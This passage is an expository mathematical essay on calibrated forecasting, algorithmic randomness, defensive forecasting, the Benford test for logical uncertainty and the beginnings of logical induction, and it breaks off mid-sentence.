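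The definition follows Dawid's prequential principle, under which only the actual forecasts and outcomes count, not what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different. This is useful for mathematical questions, where it is unclear what someone should say about the next digit of π if the last one had been a 4 instead of a 3. Vovk and Shen proved that the definition is equivalent to one that does use forecasts for every possible history: a record is random exactly when some rule that gives all those forecasts agrees with the record and makes its outcomes Martin-Löf random, even for tests that can use the rule.

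The forecaster may use information besides the earlier outcomes. For a list of computations, this includes the text of each question. The gambler can read the questions too, but has to read the forecasts in order. In the rain example, the right forecast is 2/3 after a rainy day and 1/3 after a dry one, so tomorrow's forecast reveals today's weather. Anyone who could read all the forecasts in advance would know almost every outcome and could discredit a good forecaster.

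### Why two successful forecasters must agree

Clara and Dan forecast the same outcomes, and both are calibrated on every selection made by a rule that can use both of their forecasts. Suppose that their forecasts differ by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days. Then one of them, say Clara, gives a forecast more than 0.1 higher than the other's on infinitely many days.

Suppose Clara's and Dan's forecasts are both correct, but Clara's forecast is more than 0.1 above Dan's on infinitely many days. A rule may select exactly those days, because it needs only the two forecasts. As the selected days accumulate, the frequency of rain on them must get arbitrarily close to Clara's average forecast and also to Dan's. This is impossible, because Clara's average is always more than 0.1 above Dan's. The same argument works for any other fixed gap, so the two forecasts must converge.

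Dawid concluded that the values on which successful forecasters agree can count as objective probabilities for that particular sequence, even if no event in it ever repeats. This is the kind of answer that was missing for a digit of π, because it allows a probability to be correct without a random process generating the events.

Betting shows how quickly a disagreement between forecasters becomes expensive. Suppose Clara always forecasts 50% and Dan always forecasts 10%. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) gives explicit strategies for two gamblers, one betting against Clara and the other against Dan. With these forecasts, the gamblers' capital changes as follows.

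| Outcome | Gambler against Clara | Gambler against Dan | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.5 | × 2.5 | × 1.25 |
| 0 | × 1.5 | × 0.83 | × 1.25 |

Whatever happens, the product of the two fortunes grows by 25% a day. After 100 days it is about 4.9 billion, so at least one gambler has turned a dollar into $70,000 or more. For forecasts $p$ and $q$ in general, the product grows each day by the factor

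$$\frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right)^2} \geq \frac{1}{1-(p-q)^2}.$$

It never falls, and it exceeds every bound if $p$ and $q$ differ by some fixed amount infinitely often.

How close do the forecasts have to be? Vovk, in *On a Criterion of Randomness* (1987), takes a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for one computable forecaster and asks when it is also random for another. Provided the second forecaster never gives probability zero to something that happens, the answer is: exactly when the sum

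$$\sum_n \left[\left(\sqrt{p_n}-\sqrt{q_n}\right)^2 + \left(\sqrt{1-p_n}-\sqrt{1-q_n}\right)^2\right]$$

is finite. If the forecasts stay away from 0 and 1, this amounts to a finite sum of squared differences. Two forecasters who differ by $1/n$ on day $n$ can therefore both be correct, but if they differ by $1/\sqrt{n}$, at least one is wrong.

Agreement between forecasters can also define randomness. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) compares a forecaster with computable rivals, scoring each by the logarithm of the probabilities it gives to what happens. It considers only rivals over whom the forecaster expects a bounded total advantage. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for the forecaster exactly when every such rival's forecasts approach the forecaster's fast enough along the sequence.

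All these results concern forecasts of the next outcome. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) considers two forecasters who each announce probabilities for the entire future every day. It again shows that either a gambler can discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge. Unlike the calculation for Clara and Dan, this result doesn't bound how long that takes.

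### What the argument costs a bounded reasoner

The rule that separates Clara from Dan needs both forecasts before the outcome. If they aren't given as input, the rule has to compute them, which takes at least as long as the slower forecaster took.

The $n^k$-random sequence constructed earlier, with a fair coin's odds, is an example. Suppose Clara says 50% every time, while Dan takes the extra time to compute each member and so always correctly says 0% or 100%. Their forecasts differ by 50 points on every question, yet both pass every test by gamblers limited to $n^k$ steps. If these gamblers could read Dan's forecasts, Clara would fail at once.

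Dawid had similarly pointed out that the objective forecasts depend on how much information the forecasters take into account. For computations, they also depend on the time limit. A probability of 10% that a remote digit of π has a given value can be the only correct forecast under one time limit and wrong under a longer one.

Two forecasters who pass every gambler's test must converge if the gamblers have enough time to run both forecasters and compare them. Polynomial-time gamblers can do this for any two polynomial-time forecasters. If the forecasters are limited to at most $n^k$ steps for a fixed $k$, the gamblers need somewhat more time than the forecasters.

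### When only an interval is correct

A forecaster can also give an interval instead of a single probability. De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023), in *Randomness and Imprecision*, interpret an interval such as 40–60% as a pair of prices for a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome is 1. The forecaster will buy the ticket for 40 cents and sell it for 60 cents, so a gambler must pay 60 cents to bet on a 1 and receives only 40 cents for betting against it. Widening the interval makes the forecaster harder to beat, and at 0–100% no gambler can make money.

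De Cooman and De Bock (2017) observe in *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* that every sequence is random for some constant intervals, but that for some sequences none of these intervals is a single number. For example, if a coin has a 40% chance of landing 1 on odd days and a 60% chance on even days, the resulting sequence is almost certainly random for the interval 40–60%, but not for any narrower one, because 1s come up 40% of the time on odd days and 60% of the time on even days.

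A sequence does not always have a smallest interval for which it is random. Suppose the biases alternate above and below 50%, with the $n$th differing from it by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The sequence is then random for every interval that extends even slightly to both sides of 50%, but by Vovk's criterion it is not random for 50% itself. *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for* (2021) compares six definitions of randomness on this question.

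In both examples, a forecaster who changed the forecast daily could do better than any constant interval. In a harder case, a bounded reasoner can do no better than an interval. We list all the forecasters that run within $n^k$ steps and assign each day to one of them, so that each gets infinitely many days. If the day's forecaster forecasts 50% or more, we toss a coin with bias 0.4, and otherwise one with bias 0.6.

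Both biases lie in the interval 40–60%, so even a gambler who knows them has no favourable bet at the interval's prices. But each forecaster on the list is off by at least 10 percentage points, in a predictable direction, on infinitely many days. A gambler with slightly more time can run that forecaster and make money by betting against it. The interval is therefore correct, while every single-number forecast computable within $n^k$ steps is wrong.

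Precise forecasts exist here, since the biases themselves are correct, but they take slightly longer to compute. There is a general reason why they exist. De Cooman and colleagues show that, under some conditions on computability, randomness for an interval is a special case of randomness for a class of probability distributions. In *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011), a sequence passes the test for such a class when it is random for at least one distribution in it.

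### Outcomes that always contradict the forecast

The coin's probability in that example had to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Without this restriction, an opponent can cause much larger errors by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. In V'yugin's account, two selection rules are enough to reveal the errors. One selects the days with a forecast below 50%, when it always rains, and the other selects the remaining days, when it never does. At least one of the rules selects infinitely many days. Each forecast on those days is off by at least one half, so the average error never falls below one half.

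Dawid asked in 1982 whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can be. In Oakes's version, the opponent responds to each forecast by setting a probability of rain that differs from it. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to rain with probability 80%, and a forecast of 70% leads to rain with probability 30%.

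Unlike the weather, a computation can depend on its forecast in this way. If a program $F$ produces the forecasts, let question $n$ be "Does $F$ give its $n$th question a probability below 50%?" Then $F$ never favours the right answer, but a slightly slower program can answer every question correctly by running $F$ and checking its forecast. We can also take turns among all the fast forecasters, as with the coin, to construct one computable sequence on which all of them fail. So for some lists of questions, no deterministic forecaster within the budget is correct.

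Mathematicians disagree about how much such sequences matter. In 1985 Mark Schervish showed that uncountably many sequences each defeat every computable forecaster. Dawid replied that any computable coherent forecaster gives the set of these sequences probability zero. Belot answered that the set is nevertheless large in a standard topological sense. If two players take turns extending a sequence by as many members as they like, one of them can defeat a forecaster by contradicting its forecasts until the average error on one of the two selections exceeds 25 points, and can do this again on every turn, whatever the other player adds.

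Belot argues against the idea that rationality requires coherence, because a coherent forecaster must be certain of being calibrated. On most sequences, in this sense, the forecaster will not be. Dawid had already noticed how stubborn such a forecaster has to be. Suppose the temperature has exceeded the forecaster's median on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster still gives a 50% chance that it will exceed tomorrow's median, and can't adjust the method in response to the record without becoming incoherent.

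We can't use probability or topology to determine how common failure is for lists of computations, because there are only countably many computable sequences. The set of all of them has probability zero under fair coin flips and is also topologically negligible.

### Passing without knowledge

A forecaster can escape the contradicting opponent by tossing a coin, provided that the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the toss. Suppose the forecaster says 49% on heads and 51% on tails. The opponent can no longer arrange for rain on the 49% days and sunshine on the 51% days, because it has to choose the weather without knowing the forecast. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* shows that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can make the calibration error as small as desired on any sequence, while one who isn't loses to nature.

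This forecaster needs to know nothing about the weather. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test that runs for a finite number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. His proof treats testing as a game in which nature chooses the probabilities and the forecaster tries to pass. Whatever nature chooses, forecasting the true probabilities would probably pass. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the forecaster therefore has one randomised strategy that will probably pass whatever nature chooses.

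Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer found a way to do without the coin. In *Defensive forecasting*, the gambler announces how many tickets $S(p)$ to buy at each possible price $p$, with a negative number meaning a sale, and only then does the forecaster choose $p$. The gambler gains $S(p)(y-p)$. If $S$ is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

- If $S(p) = 0$ for some $p$, announce that $p$, and there is no bet.
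- If $S$ is positive everywhere, announce 1. The gambler pays a dollar for tickets that can't pay more than a dollar.
- If $S$ is negative everywhere, announce 0. The gambler gives tickets away for nothing.

Continuity rules out any other case. The gambler who exploits the contradicting opponent isn't continuous, because this gambler buys tickets at any price below 50 cents and switches abruptly to selling at 50. A continuous gambler would buy fewer tickets as the price approached 50 cents, so the forecaster could say 50%.

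To pass many tests at once, the forecaster gives each of many gamblers a share of the starting capital, adds up their stakes, and responds to the total. If the forecaster said exactly 50% every day, the contradicting opponent would never make it rain, and a gambler who always sold tickets would profit. As this gambler's capital grew, the point at which the total stake is zero would move to just below 50%, and the opponent would have to make it rain. The forecasts end up fluctuating around 50%, and distinguishing them takes more and more decimal places.

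That precision is essential. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) shows that randomised forecasting also works only if the forecasts can become ever finer. If the forecaster has to round to a fixed number of digits, Oakes's argument applies again. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) covers both methods and proves the continuous result for outcomes other than yes and no. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to a lemma by Leonid Levin that gives, for any test of randomness, forecasts that are ideal by that test.

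An ignorant forecaster can pass, even though successful forecasters have to agree, because everything it knows comes from the tests. Suppose that one of the gamblers can read a good meteorologist's forecasts. The strategies against Clara and Dan vary continuously with the forecasts, so the defensive forecaster can't keep disagreeing with the meteorologist without somebody getting rich. The forecaster prevents this by simulating the gambler, which requires it to read the meteorologist's forecasts too.

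This result is a serious problem for anyone trying to tell experts from charlatans, but it is mostly good news for logical uncertainty, because it shows that every sequence, even one that refers to the forecaster, has forecasts that pass a given list of continuous tests. Logical inductors use a similar construction, with traders as the tests.

A forecaster who simulates every gambler with $n^k$ steps needs more than $n^k$ steps, and must also find the forecast at which the bets cancel. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) gives a general procedure for most popular forms of calibration. The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ forecasts, but the procedure is in some cases computationally hard to carry out.

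### Tests that are hard to fake

Sandroni's theorem shows that a strategy for faking exists, but not that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) use the difficulty of computing such a strategy to protect tests against charlatans.

Factoring gives an example of the defence. Nature publishes a large number $N$, the product of two primes, and then reveals binary digits one at a time. If the digits spell the smaller prime factor of $N$, the forecaster passes the test only if the probabilities she gave those digits multiply to at least 1%. If they don't spell that factor, every forecaster passes. A forecaster who knows nature's true probabilities fails at most 1% of the time, because she fails only when the digits spell a factor that had less than a 1% chance of appearing.

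Passing the test without that knowledge is at least as hard as factoring $N$. Anyone who passes when the factor appears could find it by drawing digits at random from their announced probabilities, which would produce the factor about once in a hundred attempts or more often.

Fortnow and Vohra construct a test that runs in time proportional to the length of the record, and choose nature's probabilities so that faking it is even harder. The forecaster would have to solve problems as hard as any solvable with polynomial memory. In effect, the forecaster has to act as the prover in an interactive proof, a dialogue in which a prover with great computing power convinces a fast checker that an answer is right.

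But an honest reasoner with little computing time also fails the factoring test. Someone who can't factor $N$ has to spread belief over a huge number of candidates, so the true digits get a tiny probability, even if no equally fast gambler could have found a profitable bet. The test is applied after the outcome is known, whereas a gambler has to bet beforehand. The two kinds of test disagree only when time is limited, because a gambler with unlimited time could factor $N$ and bet on the result. Betting is the better way to judge whether a bounded reasoner's beliefs are correct, though the factoring test is better for finding out who knows the factors.

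Chung, Lui and Pass, in *Can theories be tested?*, call a test complete if informed forecasters usually pass it and sound if uninformed ones rarely do. Their main theorem shows that if nature runs in polynomial time, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass any complete polynomial-time test with high probability. The theorem does not apply to the factoring example because, if factoring is hard, nobody can quickly work out the digits from what nature has published, even knowing how nature chose the primes. Limiting the forecaster's time therefore makes a test harder for uninformed forecasters to pass only when the outcomes are hard to compute.

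A forecaster who passes every betting test in a class has left no pattern that the gamblers in that class could exploit without limit. Passing doesn't show whether the forecaster understands the subject or has just simulated the gamblers, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast is good. The forecaster would still pass after changing the first million forecasts to 50%, because the long-run averages would stay the same and no gambler could gain more than a fixed factor from the change.

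## What should be believed when truth values look like coin flips?

If the truth values of a list of statements look to every fast program like tosses of a coin that lands "true" with probability $p$, a good forecaster's probabilities for those statements should approach $p$. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) makes this requirement precise and gives an algorithm that provably meets it.

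Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be a list of all the sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An algorithm $M$ receives a number $N$ and has a limited time to output $M(N)$, its probability that $\varphi_N$ is true. It answers each sentence once and never revises the answer, so it is judged by its answers along an infinite list of similar sentences.

### The Benford test

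The test uses numbers too large to compute. In up-arrow notation a single arrow means a power, so $3 \uparrow 3 = 3^3 = 27$, and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation:

$$3\uparrow^1 k = 3^k, \qquad 3\uparrow^n 1 = 3, \qquad 3\uparrow^n k = 3\uparrow^{n-1}(3\uparrow^n (k-1)).$$

Two arrows give $3\uparrow^2 3 = 3^{27} = 7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$. Three arrows give a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, with a 3 at every level. The sentence "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is a 1" is false for $n=1$ and $n=2$. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know whether it is true for $n=3$.

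Benford's law gives the frequency of each leading digit in many naturally occurring collections of numbers. The share with leading digit $d$ is $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$, which is 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. The power $3^k$ begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of $k\log_{10}3$ is less than $\log_{10}2$, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 because $\log_{10}3$ is irrational. Of the first twenty powers of 3, six begin with a 1.

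Since $3\uparrow^n 3$ is always a power of 3, 30.1% seems the only reasonable answer for someone who can't compute the digit. Write $s_n$ for the number of the sentence about $3\uparrow^n 3$. To pass the Benford test, an algorithm's answers to these sentences must approach $\log_{10}2$, or about 0.30103:

$$M(s_n) \to \log_{10}2 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$ An algorithm could pass by having 0.30103 written into it, so the generalised Benford test requires $M$ to converge to the right probability on every list of this kind.

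A list can have the right overall frequency and still not belong to this class. An earlier version of the test, in Scott Garrabrant's blog series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used the numbers $n\uparrow^n n$. When $n$ is a power of 10, so is $n\uparrow^n n$, and its first digit is 1. These cases are too rare to affect the overall frequency, but a program can recognise them quickly, and 30.1% is the wrong probability for them.

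### Irreducible patterns

The definition of an irreducible pattern rules out such exceptions. Let $S$ be an infinite set of sentence numbers such that ZFC proves or disproves every sentence in it and some program can recognise the members within $T(N)$ steps. The time limit $T(N)$ may be as small as $N$ or as large as $3\uparrow^k N$ for some fixed $k$. Now take any program $W$, $k(W)$ bits long, and look at the members of $S$ that it accepts within the time limit. Write $r(m,W)$ for the fraction of true sentences among the first $m$ of them. $S$ is an irreducible pattern with probability $p$ if there is a single constant $c$ such that

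$$|r(m,W) - p| < c\,k(W)\sqrt{\frac{\log\log m}{m}}$$

for every $W$ and every $m \geq 3$ for which $W$ accepts at least $m$ members. $W$ is a selection rule, but it reads only the number of a sentence and has to compute any earlier truth values that it uses.

The square root comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. The law of large numbers guarantees that the frequency of heads approaches a coin's bias but, as *Randomness, pseudorandomness and models of arithmetic* (2012) points out, gives no rate. After $m$ tosses the frequency typically misses $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, but anyone who keeps tossing will occasionally see larger misses. With probability 1, the misses come close to

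$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)\ln\ln m}{m}}$$

again and again, and exceed it by any fixed percentage only finitely often. For $p = 0.301$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the typical miss is 0.46 percentage points and this limit is 0.97 points. The factor $\sqrt{\log\log m/m}$ in the definition is about 0.015 at $m = 10{,}000$ and 0.0016 at a million. If it shrank any faster, a real coin would fail.

The allowed deviation from $p$ grows with the program length $k(W)$ to account for luck. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, and if each were a program, some would pick far too many true sentences by chance. A long program can also contain a list of true sentences. With $c=1$, the definition allows the frequency of true sentences among the first 10,000 that a 20-bit program picks to differ from $p$ by up to 30 percentage points, but by only 3.2 points among the first million.

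Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this allowance is large enough by letting independent coin tosses decide the truth values. If a program has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of exceeding some margin, it has at most a chance $\varepsilon^2$ of exceeding roughly twice that margin. A program of at least $2^\ell$ bits therefore exceeds its own margin with probability at most $\varepsilon^{2^\ell}$. At most $2^{2^{\ell+1}}$ programs have fewer than $2^{\ell+1}$ bits, so the chance that any program at all exceeds its margin is at most

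$$\sum_\ell \varepsilon^{2^\ell}\,2^{2^{\ell+1}} = \sum_\ell (4\varepsilon)^{2^\ell}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the sum is about 4%, and increasing $c$ makes it as small as we like. So coin tosses produce an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

### Do other definitions of randomness imply this one?

In a footnote, Garrabrant and colleagues say they believe that any reasonable definition inspired by algorithmic randomness would imply theirs. This is wrong for definitions that use only selection rules. Von Mises and *Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity* (by Merkle, Miller and colleagues) both require the selected frequencies to converge but set no limit on how slowly.

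For a counterexample, suppose that the $n$th toss lands 1 with probability $1/2 + 1/(4n^{1/4})$. Lutz and Schweizer, in *Feasible Reductions to Kolmogorov-Loveland Stochastic Sequences*, use a lemma of Alexander Shen about coins whose biases tend computably to one half. It shows that any sequence that is Martin-Löf random for these coins passes every computable selection rule, even rules that read the members out of order. But the frequency of 1s exceeds one half by about 3.3 points after 10,000 tosses and by 0.033 points after a trillion, when $\sqrt{\log\log m/m}$ has fallen to 0.00018 points. The excess shrinks too slowly for any constant multiple $c$ of that quantity to bound it. The sequence is therefore not an irreducible pattern, even though a forecast of 50% is right in the limit. For the same reason, the definition excludes questions whose right probability drifts like $1/\ln N$.

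Ville's sequences, in which no initial segment has more 0s than 1s, don't refute the footnote in this way. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) notes that they violate the law of the iterated logarithm. They violate it because the frequency stays on one side of one half, whereas the definition of an irreducible pattern only limits how far the frequency may be from one half.

The footnote is closer to the truth for betting. Wang, in *Randomness and Complexity*, proved that sequences random to polynomial-time gamblers obey the law of the iterated logarithm. A gambler can also bet only on the sentences that $W$ accepts, so the law holds for those too. (Wang also constructed a sequence that is random in Schnorr's sense but fails one of Church's selection rules. That is no counterexample here, because Church's rules can read the earlier outcomes and $W$ can't.)

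However, this argument gives each $W$ its own constant, and the definition requires one $c$ for all of them. A single gambler can provide it by splitting a dollar among strategies for all the programs, with $2^{-k(W)}$ dollars for each. If the gambler's total capital stays bounded, no strategy has multiplied its share by more than a constant times $2^{k(W)}$, which keeps every $W$ within its margin. But the gambler has to simulate all the programs, which takes much longer than $T(N)$, so the argument fails for gamblers limited to $T(N)$ steps. It does show that Martin-Löf randomness for $p$ is enough to satisfy the definition, and so is randomness to gamblers with enough extra time.

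The earlier construction of $n^k$-random sequences also works against this gambler, so for any computable $p$ there are lists of computations whose answers form an irreducible pattern.

### Why not keep the programs that were right?

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) gives an example in which a natural method for finding $p$ fails. The method is to try many short programs, keep those that answered the earlier questions correctly, and use their predictions.

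Let $f(n)$ be a bit that takes $2^n$ steps to compute. To anyone with less time, it looks like the flip of a coin that has a 1/3 chance of giving a 1. Question $2k$ asks for $f(2k)$. Question $2k+1$ asks whether $f(2k+1)$ and $f(10^k)$ differ. A reasoner with little time should assign probability 1/3 to a 1 on even-numbered questions and $2 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = 4/9$ to a "yes" on odd-numbered ones.

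By question $10^k$, a program has enough time to compute $f(2k+1)$. It can look up its earlier guess on question $2k+1$ and work out which value of $f(10^k)$ would make that guess correct. If it answers with that value, both answers are right whenever the earlier guess was right, while a program that guesses independently must get two separate guesses right. Programs that reuse their earlier guesses therefore survive, and they answer 1 on question $10^k$ with probability 4/9 or 5/9 instead of 1/3.

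### A contest between two patterns

The 2015 algorithm compares frequencies within patterns instead of rewarding programs for a perfect record. Given $N$, it tries every candidate probability $P$ from 0 to 1 in steps of $1/N$ and scores each by a contest between two imaginary players. Each player chooses a program of at most $\log N$ bits that accepts $N$ within the time limit. The defender proposes a pattern $X$ in which about a fraction $P$ of the sentences are supposed to be true. The challenger proposes a pattern $Y$ that picks out part of $X$ where the fraction differs.

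The algorithm goes through the sentences that both programs accept, in order, and runs a theorem prover on each for $T(N)$ steps. It stops at the first sentence that the prover fails to settle. If it has settled $Q$ sentences by then and a fraction $F$ of them are true, the score is

$$B_N(X,Y,P) = \max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F-P|\sqrt{Q}}{K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right),$$

where $K$ is a program's length in bits. The defender tries to keep the score low, which takes a short $X$ and a frequency close to $P$. The challenger tries to raise it, which takes a short $Y$ and a large discrepancy. The output is the $P$ that achieves

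$$\min_P\ \max_Y\ \min_X\ B_N(X,Y,P).$$

In this formula the defender sees $Y$ before choosing $X$. The convergence proof also works if the defender chooses $X$ first. That order is closer to the search described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) for a simple reference class that passes tests for pseudorandomness.

The proof that the output converges assumes that $\varphi_N$ belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability $p$ and that the program $Z$ recognises the pattern. One lemma in the proof shows that the $P$ nearest to $p$ always gets a low score. If the defender plays $Z$, then whatever $Y$ the challenger plays, the sentences that $Y$ and $Z$ have in common are a selection from the irreducible pattern, so $F$ lies within $c\,K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q/Q}$ of $p$. The factor $K(Y)$ cancels, and the score for this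 $P$ stays below $C = K(Z)+c$, however large $N$ is.

The other lemma shows that every wrong answer eventually gets a higher score. Let $P$ differ from $p$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and let the challenger play $Z$. If the defender plays an $X$ of $C$ bits or more, its length alone makes the score at least $C$. Only finitely many programs are shorter. If one of them has only finitely many sentences in common with the pattern, the defender can't use it once $N$ is large. For each of the others, $F$ tends to $p$, so the discrepancy stays near $\varepsilon$ or above while $\sqrt{Q/\log\log Q}$ grows without bound. From some $N$ on, every $P$ that is off by $\varepsilon$ or more therefore gets a higher score than the $P$ nearest to $p$.

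The theorem does not specify how soon this happens. Suppose that $Z$ is 20 bits long, that both players can use only $Z$, and that exactly 30.103% of the settled sentences are true. Then every $P$ within $400\sqrt{\ln\ln Q/Q}$ of that frequency gets a score of 20, and the published pseudocode returns the lowest such $P$.

| Settled sentences | Probabilities tied for the best score | Output |
|---|---|---|
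| 10,000 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 to 0.95 | 0 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.294 to 0.308 | 0.294 |

A person would have settled on 30% long before the ten-thousandth example.

The running time is of order $T(N)\,N^4\log T(N)$. There are about $N$ candidates for $P$, at most about $N$ programs for each player, and up to $N$ sentences to check. Simulating a program for $T(N)$ steps takes about $T(N)\log T(N)$ steps. Even with $T(N) = N$, the thousandth sentence would take on the order of $10^{16}$ steps. As in defensive forecasting, the forecaster uses more time than the tests it has to pass.

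### What the theorem leaves out

The algorithm has almost nothing to learn from on the Benford sentences themselves. It can quickly settle the cases $n=1$ and $n=2$, both false, but for $n=3$ the known methods need more steps than a tower of seven trillion 3s. If the pattern is irreducible, the algorithm's answers do converge, but only at sentence numbers that nobody will ever reach or with a time limit too long for anyone to use. People arrive at 30% without any examples, by noticing that $3\uparrow^n 3$ is a power of 3.

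Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern, or even that 30.1% of them are true, but the theorem doesn't depend on this example. The 2016 version treats Benford's law for these numbers as a likely conjecture and says that any other sequence that grows fast enough and obeys the law would also work. Garrabrant had similarly invited doubters to substitute a sequence they believed to be pseudorandom.

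A more basic difficulty is that a single sentence in the list that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove stops the algorithm's count for good. The algorithm stops at the first unsettled sentence because skipping it could bias the count. For example, a small factor immediately proves that a large number is composite, while a proof that a number is prime may take longer. Counting only the settled cases would then make nearly all the numbers look composite.

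*Benford Test with Gaps* asks what probabilities an algorithm should assign to a list of sentences that look randomly true, false or undecidable. If 30% look true and 50% look false, it requires only that the probabilities approach the interval from 30% to 50%, since the undecidable 20% can count as either true or false. The post describes no algorithm that achieves this. It argues that a stricter requirement, convergence to the share of true sentences among the decidable ones (here 37.5%), is impossible to meet because one can construct sentences whose truth depends on the algorithm's own answers.

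The algorithm also isn't designed to be coherent. It gives only one answer per sentence, so Garrabrant and colleagues examine its long-run behavior on a sentence $\psi$ through the equivalent sentences $\psi$, $\neg\neg\psi$, $\neg\neg\neg\neg\psi$ and so on. If ZFC proves $\psi$, these sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the answers converge to 1. If ZFC disproves $\psi$, the answers converge to 0, and if it does neither, they might not converge.

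### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, started from the laws of probability instead. Their algorithm may revise its opinions, and $M_n(\varphi)$ is its probability for $\varphi$ at stage $n$. To rule out a reasoner who believes anything at all until a proof turns up, they impose conditions on lists of sentences that a program can write out quickly, reaching the $n$th sentence in time polynomial in $n$:

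- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence on a list provably implies the next, $M_n(\varphi_n)$ converges.
- If the axioms prove for every $n$ that exactly one of $\varphi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ is true, then $M_n(\varphi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n)$ tends to 1.

These conditions force the algorithm's probabilities to reflect logical relations before it could find the proofs. Suppose $\varphi_n$ and $\psi_n are provably equivalent for every $n$, but the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. Exactly one of $\varphi_n$, $\neg\varphi_n$ and a contradiction is true, as is exactly one of $\psi_n$, $\neg\varphi_n$ and a contradiction. Subtracting the sum of the probabilities in one triple from the sum in the other shows that $M_n(\varphi_n) - M_n(\psi_n)$ tends to 0. Similarly, if a fast program outputs only theorems, their probabilities tend to 1. A list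 may also repeat one sentence forever, so the probability of each sentence converges, and the limits are coherent.

An algorithm that satisfies the conditions draws programs at random and treats their outputs as claims about which sentences are true. At stage $n$ it draws $2^n$ programs and accepts each one's claims unless a search through proofs of length up to $2^n$ finds an inconsistency. $M_n(\varphi)$ is the probability that $\varphi$ is among the accepted claims. A program that lists true relations has a fixed chance of being picked in each draw, so with enough draws it almost certainly appears. A single stage may take exponential time or longer.

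Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to assign 10% probability to a 7 at a remote position of π. For the digits at positions $2^n$, inductive coherence requires the probabilities of the ten possible values to approach a sum of 1, but it doesn't determine the probability of each value. The Benford algorithm would give each value 10%, provided that the digits form irreducible patterns.

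The 2015 paper left open whether one algorithm could pass the generalised Benford test and also converge on every sentence, and whether the limits could be coherent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains why this looks possible but isn't easy. The two demands can't conflict, because the Benford test concerns only sentences that the axioms prove or disprove, and the choice of a coherent limit concerns only the remaining sentences. But no procedure can tell in general which sentences the axioms prove or disprove, so we can't simply use one algorithm for those and another for the rest. Later in 2016, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues combined the two aims in logical induction, the criterion that Yuan explains in a blog post about their paper.

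## What if no fast trader can profit from the beliefs?

Anyone who states a probability can also treat it as a price. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who each day posts a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence and must buy or sell at that price. The reasoner's beliefs pass if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In effect, this test limits the computing time of Hacking's bookmaker, who could profit only by knowing the digit of π.

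### Prices, traders and plausible worlds

A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite set of theorems each day and never withdraws one. On day $n$, the standard example publishes every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The price on day $n$ of a share in the sentence $\varphi$ is written $P_n(\varphi)$. The share is worth a dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents stands for a belief of 10% in $\varphi$.

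On day $n$, a trader has a number of steps polynomial in $n$ to write down an order. The order is a formula that gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy, based on all prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means a sale. The formula must be continuous, like the gambler's stakes in defensive forecasting.

Most of a trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet, so their value is unknown. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. A plausible world can still be impossible. For example, a remote digit of π is both a 4 and a 7 in some plausible worlds, until the deductive process publishes something that rules this out.

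Let $T_i$ be the trader's order on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and let $W(T_i)$ be its value in the world $W$. The trader exploits the market if the set

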